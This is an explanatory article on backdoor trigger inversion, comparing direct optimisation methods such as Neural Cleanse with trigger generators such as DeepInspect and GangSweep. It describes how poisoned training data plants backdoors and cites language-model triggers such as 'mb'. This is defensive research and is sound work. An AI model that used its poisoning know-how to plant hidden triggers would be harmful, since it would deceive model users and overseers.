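# Recovering backdoor triggers: learned generators versus direct optimisation

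## Backdoors, triggers and what it means to recover one

A backdoor, which some researchers call a trojan, is a behaviour that someone plants in a machine-learning model and that appears only when the input contains a chosen pattern, called the trigger. The trigger can be a sticker on a road sign, a colour filter over a photograph, a phrase in a prompt, or a sequence of moves by an opponent in a game. Without the trigger, the model works as its user expects. Trigger inversion means recovering the trigger from a trained model without any example of it. Researchers attempt this in two main ways. In direct optimisation, an algorithm solves for the trigger's pixels, words or moves. In the other approach, the defender uses a trigger generator, a second model that outputs candidate triggers, and adjusts it according to how the suspect model responds.

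### Planting a backdoor

Attackers usually plant a backdoor by altering the training data. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave one of the first demonstrations in *BadNets*, using 8,612 images of US traffic signs and a detector that sorts signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They copied stop-sign images, pasted a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note onto each copy, and relabelled the copies "speed limit". Then they trained the detector on the originals and the altered copies together.

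Ordinary training can implant a backdoor. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (Guo, Tondi and Barni, 2021) describes training as minimising the sum of two errors, one over clean examples with their proper labels and one over poisoned examples with the attacker's labels. If the model has enough capacity, training can make both errors small. The model then learns to recognise road signs and also to classify signs with a yellow square as "speed limit".

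The resulting detector classified 90.3% of stop signs bearing the yellow square as speed-limit signs. This is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of inputs from other classes that the model assigns to the attacker's chosen target class when the trigger is present. The detector's average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, compared with 90.0% for one trained without the backdoor. Gu and colleagues also photographed a stop sign near their office with a real Post-it note stuck on it, and the detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

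The gap of 0.7 percentage points is the important figure for a defender. A buyer who checks the detector on held-out images will see roughly the accuracy they were promised, because none of those images contains a yellow square. Gao, Doan and colleagues (2020) make the general point in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* that accuracy on clean test samples cannot separate a backdoored model from a clean one. The attacker also doesn't need to poison many training images. Guo and colleagues cite an attack on face recognition, triggered by a pair of black-framed glasses, that reached an ASR above 90% when about one training image in ten thousand carried the trigger.

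### What the defender has to work with

The defender doesn't know to look for a yellow square, though testing for one would take only a minute. The defender often can't inspect the training images either, where the mislabelled stop signs would be fairly easy to spot. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of the US intelligence research programme TrojAI, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) explain that the programme concentrated on finished models because many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and know little or nothing about how they were trained.

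The defender has only the model and, usually, a small set of clean data, meaning correctly labelled examples without triggers. *UNICORN* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2023), a method for inverting several kinds of image trigger, uses only ten clean images per class. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), a method for models that match images with text, needs only unlabelled images unrelated to the model's task. The defender doesn't know the target class either, so most methods try every class in turn.

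A defender may have white-box or black-box access to the model. With white-box access, the defender can read the weights and compute gradients, which show for every pixel at once how a small change would raise or lower a given class's score. With black-box access, the defender can only submit inputs and look at outputs.

A defender with white-box access could skip recovering the trigger and look for statistical oddities in the weights. Reese and colleagues describe several such methods. They are fast, but they output only a probability that the model has a backdoor. A recovered trigger is better evidence. The defender can look at it, paste it onto new images to see whether it works, and use it to repair the model.

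### One objective, two choices of unknown

Most trigger inversion, by either route, starts from some version of this problem:

$$\min_{d}\;\; \frac{1}{|D_t|}\sum_{x \in D_t} L\big(f(A(x,d)),\,t\big)\;+\;\lambda\,R(d)$$

Here $f$ is the suspect model, whose weights stay fixed, and $t$ is the class under suspicion. $D_t$ is the defender's set of clean inputs from classes other than $t$, and $|D_t|$ is the number of inputs in it. The candidate trigger is $d$, and $A(x,d)$ is the rule that applies it to an input $x$. The loss $L$ is small when $f$ gives class $t$ a high probability; a common choice is the negative logarithm of that probability. The regulariser $R(d)$ is a penalty that favours some candidates over others, and $\lambda$ sets how much it counts.

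The objective averages over $D_t$ because a single $d$ has to work on every input. Changing one image so that a model misclassifies it is much easier, and is possible in most models whether or not they have a backdoor. Averaging over all the other classes also assumes that the trigger works whatever the input's true class, as Guo and colleagues explicitly state. If an attacker's sticker affects stop signs but not warning signs, the true trigger will score badly on this objective.

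The rule $A$ is easy to skip over, and a lot depends on it. For a patch, $d$ has two parts, a mask $m$ and a pattern $p$, and

$$A(x,d) = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot p,$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. Where the mask is 1 the pattern replaces the image, and where it is 0 the image stays as it was. For the yellow square, $m$ is 1 inside the square and $p$ is yellow there. A natural regulariser is the total size of the mask, since an attacker who wants to go unnoticed will probably use a small patch. *CLIP-Inspector* has a different rule. It adds one perturbation to the whole image, with no mask, and in place of a weighted penalty it forbids any pixel value to change by more than 4/255 of its range.

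Neither rule can properly express a trigger that warps the image, because a warp changes different pixels by different amounts in every picture. Searching more thoroughly over $d$ won't fix that. Wang and colleagues therefore generalise the rule by converting the image into another representation, applying the mask and pattern there, and converting back.

Direct optimisation treats every entry of $d$ as a free variable. The defender starts from a random mask and pattern, measures the objective, moves each entry slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats until the candidate flips nearly all the images. The defender then does the same for each remaining class. Neural Cleanse, the 2019 method on which much of this work builds, then compares the results across classes and flags the model if one class has a far smaller trigger than the rest.

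With a trigger generator, the defender writes $d = G_w(z)$, where $z$ is random noise and $G_w$ is a neural network with parameters $w$. The objective has the same form as before, but it is averaged over draws of $z$, and the defender solves for $w$. Guo and colleagues describe a method in which the network also receives the class number, so one generator serves all classes. Its design comes from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator and a discriminator train against each other, but here the suspect model replaces the discriminator and stays fixed. After training, each new draw of $z$ gives another candidate trigger. Some generators, including MESA, are designed to cover the full range of triggers that work.

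A generator can also take the input and return an altered version, $G_w(x)$. There is then no separate $A$, and the trigger can differ between inputs. *BadLLM-TG* (2026) uses this form for text, with a language model as the generator, although its defender has the poisoned training set as well as the model.

How different are the two routes, really? With white-box access, less than the names suggest. Let $g$ be the gradient of the objective with respect to $d$, which the defender gets by running altered inputs forward through $f$ and the error back. Direct optimisation takes the step

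$$d \leftarrow d - \eta\, g,$$

with $\eta$ a small step size. The generator's step, for a given draw of noise, is

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, J^{\top} g,$$

where $J$ records how each entry of the generator's output changes with each parameter. The same $g$ appears in both. If the suspect model's gradients point towards the backdoor, both routes can use them, and if an attacker has managed to flatten those gradients, both are in trouble. The factor $J^{\top}$ is what the generator adds. It ties pixels together, so that some changes to the trigger become easy and others hard.

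A large enough network can output any $d$, so using a generator does not by itself rule out any bad candidates. To rule them out, the defender needs a regulariser, a narrower architecture, or a pretrained prior. A pretrained prior is a generative model already trained on ordinary data, and it limits which candidates can come up.

A defender without access to gradients has to estimate $g$ from many queries or treat the suspect model's output as a score to improve by trial and error. Text raises a related difficulty because a word cannot change by a small amount. *BadLLM-TG* trains its generator by reinforcement learning, which needs only a score.

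The two routes also overlap. Wang and colleagues solve directly for the mask and pattern while training two networks to convert to the other representation and back, so their unknowns include both pixels and network weights.

### Three measures of success

Researchers report at least three different things under the heading of success, and a method can do well on one and badly on another.

Detection accuracy is the share of models that a method correctly labels as backdoored or clean. Many evaluations use a related measure, ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Reese and colleagues recount that TrojAI adopted ROC-AUC as its main measure after an earlier one had led teams to spend much of their time calibrating probabilities.

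Fidelity is how closely the recovered trigger matches the attacker's. For images this can be a plain distance. *PureDiffusion* (2024), on backdoors in image generators, uses the square root of the summed squared differences between the two triggers. For text, researchers can check how much of the attacker's phrase the search has found. In the experiments of *CSO-LLM* (2026), several methods recovered the one-token trigger "mb" on some combinations of model and dataset and missed it on others, and the gap between the best method and the rest was especially wide for the phrase "Tell me seriously." (Reese and colleagues also use the word "fidelity" for a score of how well a repair works, which is another matter.)

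Attack success rate (ASR) after removal measures how often the attacker's own trigger still works after the defender has repaired the model. To repair it, the defender adds the recovered trigger to some clean images (20% of them in Neural Cleanse), keeps their correct labels and trains the model a little further, so that it unlearns the association. The defender also checks whether accuracy on clean inputs has fallen.

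An invented example shows how a method can detect a backdoor well without recovering the trigger or helping to remove it, and the reverse. In a road-sign classifier with ten classes, a yellow square sends any sign to "speed limit". One method returns a scatter of blue dots near the top of the image. The dots send 96% of images to "speed limit", and every other class needs a pattern ten times larger, so the method correctly flags the model and identifies the target class. But the dots look nothing like the attacker's sticker, and after the defender retrains the model to ignore them, the yellow square still works on 80% of signs. A second method returns the yellow square almost exactly, and retraining with it brings the ASR down to 3%. However, this method also finds compact patches that work in clean models, so it wrongly flags half of them. The first method is better for screening a thousand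 downloaded models, and the second is better for repairing a model already known to be backdoored.

A high ASR for a recovered trigger, such as the blue dots' 96%, mostly shows that the minimisation went well, not that the search found the real trigger. Wang and colleagues distinguish the ASR of the recovered trigger from that of the original, and they note that patterns merely similar to the original can also set off a backdoor. In some of their tests the recovered trigger worked better than the attacker's, which they find unsurprising because the search optimises for that.

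Real methods differ in the same way. *TIJO* (2023) deals with models that answer questions about pictures. Triggers recovered in the model's feature space, the internal numbers that an object detector extracts from an image, activated purely visual backdoors at rates at or near 100%. Image patches reconstructed from those triggers mostly had success rates close to zero. The feature-space triggers may be good enough to detect a backdoor, but they don't help a guard who needs to know what sticker to look for. PICCOLO, a text method that Reese and colleagues describe, does not try to recover the exact trigger. It finds likely trigger words and then checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them, and it reached a ROC-AUC of about 0.9 across thousands of models.

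Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Isolate Trigger* that earlier evaluations paid less attention to fidelity than to detection and repair. They argue that fidelity deserves more attention because, in their experiments, closer matches between recovered and real triggers went with better detection and repair. They also found that, on face-recognition models, Neural Cleanse tended to reconstruct the target person's face instead of the trigger.

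A comparison of direct optimisation with trigger generators therefore needs more than a single score, and four points matter most. The first is search quality, meaning how reliably a method reaches a low value of the objective and whether it finds the planted trigger or something else that happens to work. The second is how regularisation steers the search towards plausible triggers, and what it wrongly excludes. The third is whether a method that recovers patches also works on filters, warps, phrases or an opponent's moves. The fourth is computing time, which for most of these methods grows in proportion to the number of classes, so a search that is fast on ten road signs can become very slow on a face recogniser with thousands of identities.

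## The case for optimising the trigger directly

Supporters of direct optimisation point out that most triggers are small. A yellow square on a stop sign, for example, is almost fully described by its position, shape and colour, so they treat those properties as the unknowns and solve for them. The search has few unknowns, the penalty that keeps the trigger small is easy to interpret, and the defender doesn't have to design and train a second network.

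For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels, a common size in backdoor experiments, direct optimisation has 4,096 unknowns. The mask has one value per pixel (1,024 in total), and the pattern has three, for red, green and blue (3,072 in total). A generator can easily have far more unknowns. A single fully connected layer that turns 100 random numbers into 3,072 pixel values has 307,200 weights. The direct count rises with resolution, to 200,704 for an image of 224 by 224, but stays at four per pixel.

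### Neural Cleanse, step by step

Wang, Yao and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Cleanse*, turned this view into a working method. They describe a backdoor as a shortcut. In a clean model, pushing every image into the class "speed limit" means overwriting a good deal of each image. In a backdoored model, a small sticker is enough. Let $\delta_k$ be the smallest change that sends all inputs to class $k$, let $t$ be the attacker's target class, and let $|T|$ be the size of the attacker's trigger. Then

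$$\delta_t \;\le\; |T| \;\ll\; \min_{k \ne t} \delta_k .$$

The left-hand part holds almost by definition, since the attacker's own trigger is one of the changes that work. The right-hand part is an assumption that every other class needs a much larger change, and several of the method's failures are cases where that assumption is false.

The search uses the stamping rule from the previous section. A pixel's three colours share one mask value between 0 and 1. If a pixel has brightness 200 and the pattern is 0 there and the mask is 0.1, the stamped pixel has brightness 180. Attackers normally use masks of only 0s and 1s, but the defender allows values in between because gradient descent needs to move the mask in small steps.

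The penalty is the sum of the mask values, which equals the number of pixels the trigger replaces if the mask contains only 0s and 1s. Increasing the penalty's weight $\lambda$ makes the trigger smaller but may stop it from working, so Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search to keep the trigger flipping more than 99% of the clean images.

The outlier test then uses the mask sizes, one per class. Suppose a ten-class model gives sizes of 62, 75, 58, 14, 80, 66, 71, 85, 60 and 70 pixels.

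- The median size is 68.
- The distances from 68 are 6, 7, 10, 54, 12, 2, 3, 17, 8 and 2, and their median is 7.5. Statisticians call this the median absolute deviation.
- Multiplying 7.5 by 1.4826 gives 11.12. For normally distributed data, this constant turns the median absolute deviation into an estimate of the standard deviation.
- The class with a mask of 14 pixels has an anomaly index of 54 ÷ 11.12, or about 4.9.

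Wang and colleagues flag any class whose index is above 2 and whose mask is smaller than the median, so they would call this model backdoored and name the fourth class as the target. The class with 85 pixels has an index of 1.5, and they would ignore it anyway because its mask is larger than the median. Using medians matters because a single tiny mask barely moves them. With the ordinary mean and standard deviation, the fourth class would score only about 2.6.

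The cutoff of 2 is a rule of thumb. If the sizes for clean classes followed a normal curve, about 2.3% of them would fall below it by chance. That is one class in a model with 43 classes and 29 in a model with 1,283.

### What it found in 2019

Wang and colleagues tested six backdoored models and clean versions of them. For four, they poisoned the training data with a white square in the bottom right corner, covering roughly 1% of the image. The other two were face recognisers from the inventors of Trojan Attack, who design a trigger to excite particular neurons and then retrain the model to respond to it. Those triggers covered 7% of the image. Every backdoored model had an anomaly index above 3, and every clean model had one below 2.

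| Model | Classes | Attacker's trigger (pixels) | Recovered mask size | Attack success before repair | Attack success after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 10 | 16 | 12.0 | 99.9% | 0.6% |
| Traffic signs | 43 | 16 | 14.7 | 97.4% | 0.1% |
| Faces (YouTube Face) | 1,283 | 25 | 22.8 | 97.2% | 6.7% |
| Faces (PubFig) | 65 | 576 | 171.1 | 97.0% | 6.1% |
| Faces, Trojan Attack, square | 2,622 | 3,481 | 311.2 | 99.9% | 3.7% |
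| Faces, Trojan Attack, watermark | 2,622 | 3,598 | 574.2 | 97.6% | 0.0% |

In the first three rows, the search came close to the attacker's trigger, and in all four poisoned models it put the patch in the right place. In the two Trojan Attack models, it returned a pattern several times smaller than the attacker's trigger, in a different part of the image. Wang and colleagues think this attack disturbs neurons beyond the chosen ones, so many different patterns can set off the backdoor, and the search finds the smallest.

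Because of this mismatch, switching off the neurons that the recovered trigger excited did not repair the Trojan Attack model with the square trigger. The recovered trigger's success fell to 10.1%, but the attacker's stayed at 87.3%. Retraining with the recovered trigger worked much better, as the table shows, but the trigger contributed little in the last two rows. Retraining on clean images alone cut the attack's success there to 10.9% and 0%. In the four poisoned models, clean images alone left the attack's success above 93%, so the improvement in those models came from the recovered trigger.

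The method also flagged 23 clean classes in the backdoored YouTube Face model. That is not far from the 29 that a normal curve would predict, although the method flagged no classes in the clean version of the model.

Testing on six models with compact triggers in fixed positions was a good start in 2019, but it is weak evidence by present standards. Much wider testing has since supported the approach. In their review of the TrojAI programme, Reese and colleagues judge trigger inversion quite effective on more than half of its datasets.

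### Extra penalties and a better starting point

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *TABOR*, kept the mask and pattern and added penalties. When they ran the basic search on traffic-sign models, its wrong answers included scattered specks, large blobs and compact patches that covered the sign. Even the right answers tended to spill over the edges of the real trigger. Their objective therefore penalises large masks, stray colour outside the mask and abrupt differences between neighbouring values. Another term blanks out the trigger's area and requires the model to recognise what remains, which penalises patches that hide the sign. A last term requires the trigger to produce the target class without the rest of the image, which helps remove unnecessary pixels. The six weights rise while the trigger keeps working and fall when it stops. The outlier test replaces mask size with a score that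 combines size, scatter and three success rates. On 18 of 20 backdoored traffic-sign models, the recovered mask overlapped the real one better than Neural Cleanse's did. For an 8 by 8 white square in the bottom right corner, the overlap score rose from 0.58 to 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. However, Guo and colleagues consider only simple shapes and symbols in the corners of images, and the blanking term relies on that assumption, so it would penalise a trigger in the middle of a sign much as it penalises a false alarm.

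The recovered trigger also depends on where the optimisation starts. In *ABS*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) planted a backdoor that made a classifier label images containing a yellow rectangle as "airplane". Neural Cleanse recovered something close to the rectangle in 60% of runs and a wing-like shape in the other 40%, depending only on the random starting values. ABS first looks for internal neurons that might reveal the backdoor. It feeds in a clean image, changes one neuron's activation while holding the rest of that layer fixed, and records how the class scores respond. A neuron is suspicious if it strongly raises one class, and no other, on every image tried. For each of the ten most suspicious neurons, ABS then solves for a small mask and pattern that excite that neuron without affecting its neighbours. Liu and colleagues tested 177 backdoored and 144 clean models with one image per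 class. In nearly every backdoored model, the recovered triggers changed the classification of at least 90% of the held-out images, while the best trigger from a clean model reached 80%. Some of the clean-model triggers resembled antlers, which make a model classify most images as deer if it has learned to recognise deer by their antlers. The method relies on a single neuron being enough to reveal the backdoor, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a more sophisticated attack could spread the behaviour over several.

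### Removing the mask

TABOR and ABS both keep the product of mask and pattern. Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, argue that this product is itself the problem, because it fills the loss surface with local dips where the search gets stuck. (The loss surface is the objective pictured as a landscape over all possible triggers, with the best trigger at the lowest point.)

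The gradients show how this can happen. For one pixel and one colour, the stamped value is $x' = x + m(p-x)$. If $g$ is the slope of the classification loss with respect to $x'$, then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p} = m\,g, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial m} = g\,(p-x),$$

where the expression for $m$ adds up over the three colours. The pattern learns at a rate set by the mask, and the mask learns at a rate set by the pattern.

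Suppose a grey pixel has value 0.5, and turning it white would help the trigger, so $g = -1$. If the pattern starts at 0.2, the slope for the mask is $(-1)(0.2-0.5) = +0.3$, so gradient descent lowers the mask. The pattern moves towards white, but more slowly as the mask shrinks, and the size penalty shrinks the mask further. If the mask reaches zero before the pattern passes 0.5, the pattern's gradient is also zero and it stops changing. The search then drops a pixel that belonged in the trigger, only because the pattern started too dark.

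Tao and colleagues plot the loss along two random directions around an optimum. The surface for Neural Cleanse has several separate dips, while the surface for their method descends along one valley. The plot covers only two directions in a space with thousands of dimensions, so it is suggestive at best, and their measurements of the resulting triggers are more persuasive.

Tao and colleagues also found that the mask penalty doesn't reliably show how many pixels a trigger changes. A mask sum of 36 could mean 36 fully replaced pixels, or about 720 pixels each altered by 5%. In practice Neural Cleanse tends to produce the second kind. In one search for a pattern that would make a classifier of 32 by 32 images label planes as dogs, it changed 725 of the 1,024 pixels and succeeded on 66% of test images. Many of its mask values were below 0.1, but these small changes contributed to the result,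 because the success rate began to fall quickly once Tao and colleagues had cut the trigger to about 150 pixels. Their own method reached 83% with 39 pixels.

That method has no mask. Each colour value of each pixel gets two unknowns, $b^{+}$ for an increase and $b^{-}$ for a decrease:

$$x' = \mathrm{clip}\Big(x + \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh b^{+}+1\big)v - \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh b^{-}+1\big)v\Big).$$

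Here $v$ is the largest possible pixel value, 255, and clip keeps the result within the valid range. The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that flattens out at −1 and 1, so each bracketed term gives a change between nothing and the maximum. The penalty adds up the changes themselves:

$$L_{\text{pixel}} = \sum_{\text{pixels}} \Big[\max_{c}\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh\tfrac{b^{+}}{10}+1\big) + \max_{c}\tfrac{1}{2}\big(\tanh\tfrac{b^{-}}{10}+1\big)\Big].$$

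Dividing by 10 stretches the curve and makes the penalty smoother. Because the penalty uses the maximum over the three colours, a pixel already changed in red can change equally in green and blue without increasing the penalty, so the penalty approximates a count of altered pixels.

Using two curves makes it easier for the search to leave pixels unchanged. With a single curve running from full decrease to full increase, "no change" would lie at the steepest point, where the search would have difficulty settling. With two, "no change" lies on a long flat stretch of each, so a pixel can stay unchanged but can still change if that would reduce the loss. In ten runs of the plane-to-dog search, the single-curve version altered all 1,024 pixels, compared with about 39 for the two-curve version.

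This method has 2 × 3,072 = 6,144 unknowns for a 32 by 32 image, 50% more than Neural Cleanse, so the improvement can't come from having fewer unknowns. Supporters of direct optimisation often cite the number of unknowns, but it matters less than the shape of the loss surface.

The measured gains are large. Tao and colleagues searched for a trigger for every pair of classes in a clean ten-class model trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Their triggers succeeded on 78.2% of unseen images on average, compared with 65.5% for Neural Cleanse's, or 39.8% after trimming to the same number of pixels. On ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs, they tried eight pairs of classes with 50 images for each search. Their triggers averaged about 580 pixels and 62% success on unseen images, while Neural Cleanse's averaged about 26,500 pixels, more than half the picture, and 42% success.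 To make the model classify loggerhead turtles as kangaroos, their method needed 822 pixels for 70% success, while Neural Cleanse used 26,583 for 28%.

But all of these searches ran on clean models, where they found what Tao and colleagues call natural backdoors, patterns that work although nobody planted them. The results are strong evidence that the new method searches better, but weaker evidence that it improves detection, because the outlier test compares classes with one another. If the method shrinks the clean classes' triggers as much as the target class's, the gap between them may not widen.

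The results on planted backdoors fit that reading. Tao and colleagues added their search to K-Arm, a scanner that concentrates its effort on the most promising classes, and tested it on 300 TrojAI models. Accuracy rose about two percentage points from near 90%. They also found that recovering planted triggers requires the full formula with tanh. A simplified version, which replaces the curves in the stamping rule with straight lines and cutoffs, works as well on clean models and runs faster. They suspect that poisoning makes a model's response more irregular, so a smoother objective helps more.

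The improvement was much clearer on WaNet, an attack whose trigger is a slight warp of the whole image. On four WaNet models, Neural Cleanse gave anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.74 and missed all four, while the mask-free search gave 2.25 to 3.15 and detected them all. No fixed change to the pixels can reproduce a warp, so the search detected the backdoors without recovering their triggers. Tao and colleagues explain that the models had learned to respond to simple features such as curly lines, which a small pattern can supply.

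### Triggers that are not small patches

Critics of the direct route object that it assumes a small, fixed patch. Size alone can defeat the outlier test. In the worked example above, if the attacker had used a bigger sticker and the search had returned 48 pixels instead of 14, the anomaly index would have been 1.8 and the model would have passed as clean. Wang and colleagues saw this on traffic signs, where detection failed once the white square grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the image. The limit varies a lot between models. Wang's group could still detect a trigger covering 39% of the image in the 1,283-class face model, where clean classes need large masks, but only 18% on handwritten digits. Liu and colleagues found a far lower limit on a ten-class CIFAR-10 model, where Neural Cleanse caught every trigger up to 4% of the image, 40% of those at 6%, and none above that. They also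 question whether attackers have much reason to keep triggers small, since nobody sees the trigger until the attack.

The number of triggers also affects how well direct optimisation works. When Wang and colleagues planted separate backdoors in more than 8 of the 43 traffic-sign classes, small masks were no longer unusual and the outlier test failed, although the search still recovered each trigger. When they planted nine triggers for a single class, each run found only one, but three rounds of searching and repairing reduced the attack success rate of all nine to below 5%. A trigger that affects only one source class requires a separate search for every ordered pair of classes, or 90 searches for ten classes. They tested this approach on only one such backdoor. The survey *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) reports that Neural Cleanse and its extensions have significant difficulty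 with composite triggers, which combine several parts.

Supporters reply that direct optimisation doesn't have to assume a small patch. The trigger's form enters the objective through the stamping rule and the penalty, and the defender can change either. *CLIP-Inspector*, for example, uses a maskless rule, which suits a faint pattern spread over the whole image. Its loss measures how far the suspected class's score exceeds that of its strongest rival, so each step targets that rival. *InverTune* (2025), which also deals with models that match images with text, keeps the mask and pattern and reports that they can reconstruct scattered triggers and even changes to the whole image. That is plausible for a uniform tint, which a faint mask over every pixel can imitate, but much less so for a warp. Direct search doesn't always need gradients. The same survey describes DeBackdoor, which improves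 a smoothed version of the attack success rate using only the model's outputs, and reports near-perfect detection across several attack types.

Liu and colleagues took the reply furthest in 2019, when they replaced the stamping rule with a single layer to catch photo filters. The layer computes each new pixel from the old one and from the maximum, minimum and average of its neighbourhood. They optimised the layer's weights, penalising the filtered image's difference from the original instead of mask size. They planted two Instagram filters as triggers, and the recovered transformations flipped the classification of at least 90% of test images in every classifier they tried. Neural Cleanse detected between 17% and 33% of these backdoors, even with the full training set.

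The reply works when the defender can guess the kind of trigger. Otherwise, the defender has to run a separate search for each kind, and the scores are hard to compare because a mask's pixel count, such as 14, and a measure of how altered a filtered photograph looks have no common unit. The filter search also loses some of the original method's simplicity. Liu and colleagues describe their one-layer transformation as the simplest generative model and leave more complex ones to future work.

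## The case for training a generator of triggers

Supporters of trigger generators point out that the attacker's trigger is rarely the only pattern that activates a backdoor. A road-sign classifier backdoored to label any sign with a yellow square as "speed limit" will probably respond the same way to an orange square, or to a yellow square with a corner missing. A defender who recovers one such pattern and retrains the classifier to ignore it may leave the others working, including the attacker's own. Supporters conclude that the defender needs all the working patterns, or at least a good sample of them, which a trained generator can supply. The idea is still in use, for instance in *BadLLM-TG*, which retrains the suspect model on its generator's output.

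### How many patterns set off one backdoor?

Qiao, Yang and Li (2019), in *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, noticed the problem while running direct searches. They backdoored a CIFAR-10 classifier with a single 3 by 3 pixel trigger, then searched for the trigger repeatedly from different random starting values. The recovered patterns varied considerably between runs. Together they formed a continuous region in the space of all 3 by 3 patterns, which the paper calls the valid trigger distribution. Many of the patterns had a higher ASR than the attacker's trigger. When the trigger was a checkerboard, the region included the checkerboard, its black-and-white inverse, and a series of patterns in between.

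This generalisation is unsurprising. The poisoned training images pair the trigger with the target class, and the clean images have no trigger. The data contain no correctly labelled images with patterns that merely resemble the trigger, so the model has no examples from which to learn where the trigger stops and harmless patterns begin.

Sun, Agarwal and Kolter (2020), in *Poisoned classifiers are not only backdoored, they are fundamentally broken*, found alternative triggers without running a trigger search. They put a denoising network in front of the suspect classifier and averaged its predictions over noisy copies of each image, which makes the perturbations that fool it easier for people to interpret. They then computed large perturbations, and a person either cropped out a dense patch of unusual colour or copied its colour onto a plain square. In a five-class ImageNet model whose planted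 trigger had an attack success rate of 72.6%, two patches that looked very different from that trigger reached 89.2% and 85.8%. Patches made in the same way had much less effect on clean models, so the backdoor probably explains most of their success.

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026) go further in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, but their evidence is harder to interpret. They measured the average direction in which a trigger moves a model's internal features, then computed small changes to each image that push its features in that direction. Two repair methods cut the original trigger's ASR to between 8% and 21%, but the new perturbations still succeeded on 63% to 87% of images. Retraining with the attacker's own trigger gave a similar result in most cases. However, they computed a separate perturbation for every image, and such attacks often work on clean models too. They tested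 their clean models with the attacker's trigger pattern, which doesn't show how often freshly computed perturbations would work on those models.

When Abad and colleagues retrained CIFAR-10 models on the new perturbations, the same perturbations still worked more than 95% of the time for three of the four attacks. If these perturbations really are triggers, supporters of generators can't assume that retraining on a large and varied collection of them will repair a model.

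### DeepInspect

Chen, Fu and colleagues (2019), in *DeepInspect*, wanted to check a model without any clean data. They begin by extracting substitute images from the suspect model itself, a technique known as model inversion. For each class $t$, they adjust an input $x$ by gradient descent to minimise

$$c(x) = 1 - f_t(x) + \mathrm{AuxInfo}(x),$$

where $f_t(x)$ is the model's probability for class $t$ and the optional last term constrains what the input can look like. The resulting images may not resemble real road signs, but the model classifies them confidently, and they stand in for clean data in everything that follows.

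Chen and colleagues then train a single generator $G(z,t)$, which takes random noise $z$ and a class number $t$ and returns a perturbation for the whole image. They add the perturbation to a substitute image, with no mask, and feed the sum to the suspect model, which serves as a fixed discriminator. The generator's loss, averaged over images and noise, has three terms:

$$L = -\log f_t\big(x+G(z,t)\big) \;+\; \gamma_1\Big(D_{\text{prob}}\big(x+G(z,t)\big)-1\Big)^2 \;+\; \gamma_2\max\big(0,\;\|G(z,t)\|_1-\tau\big).$$

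The logarithm is the usual classification loss. The last term adds up the absolute changes to all pixels and penalises only the part above a limit $\tau$. If the limit is 50, a perturbation with a total of 40 incurs no penalty and one with a total of 60 incurs a penalty of 10, before weighting. Chen and colleagues choose the weights $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ so that the triggers reach an ASR of at least 95%.

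The squared term is harder to justify. It comes from ordinary GANs, where the discriminator outputs the probability that an image is genuine, and pushing that probability towards 1 makes the generated images more convincing. A road-sign classifier doesn't output that probability, so the term seems to do little more than raise the model's confidence in a class, which the logarithm already does.

Chen and colleagues decide whether the model has a backdoor by comparing the sizes of the perturbations across classes. They use nearly the same outlier test as Neural Cleanse, but they estimate the spread only from classes below the median. The test flagged all five of their backdoored models and none of the clean versions. The five included a 1,000-class ImageNet classifier and two face recognisers with 2,622 identities. Retraining on substitute images with generated triggers cut the ASR from above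 97% to between 7.4% and 9.7%, or to about 3% when they had clean data.

Chen and colleagues also compared the two methods on traffic signs with white squares of different sizes as triggers. DeepInspect detected every backdoor, while Neural Cleanse missed those with squares of 2 by 2, 12 by 12 and 16 by 16 pixels. But both methods used the substitute images, and Chen and colleagues say the two detect backdoors about equally well when clean data are available. Much of DeepInspect's advantage may therefore come from working better with poor data.

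Chen and colleagues call the method black-box because it needs only the model's confidence scores. But they describe the inversion step as gradient descent, and training a neural network generator normally uses it too, so a defender without the weights would still have to estimate gradients.

A more serious problem for the argument about a range of triggers is that DeepInspect's loss doesn't reward variety. A generator could minimise all three terms by ignoring its noise input and returning the same good trigger for a class every time. Chen and colleagues write that their generator can construct diverse patterns, but they report measurements only of the triggers' size and success.

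### GangSweep

Zhu, Ning and colleagues (2020), in *GangSweep*, use a generator that takes a clean image $x$ and returns a perturbation mask $G(x)$ to add to it. They train one such network for each class, on a small set of clean images, with the loss

$$L = \|G(x)\|_2 + \alpha \max\Big(\max_{i\neq t} f_i\big(x+G(x)\big) - f_t\big(x+G(x)\big),\; 0\Big).$$

The term multiplied by $\alpha$ measures how far the target class's score falls below the highest score of any other class, and it is zero once the target class scores highest. The other term keeps the mask faint. Zhu and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 2 when the classification term is larger and to 0.5 when the mask term is larger, so training focuses on whichever is doing worse.

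The generator could produce a different mask for every image, but when it was tested on a backdoored digit classifier, its masks for a "2" and a "6" were almost the same for the attacker's target class and resembled the real trigger. For a clean class, the two masks were different and much more random. Zhu and colleagues use this difference as a preliminary check, which they call persistence. They add the mask from one image to other images of the same class and count how many the model assigns to the suspected target. If it assigns more than 90% of them to that target, they examine the target class further.

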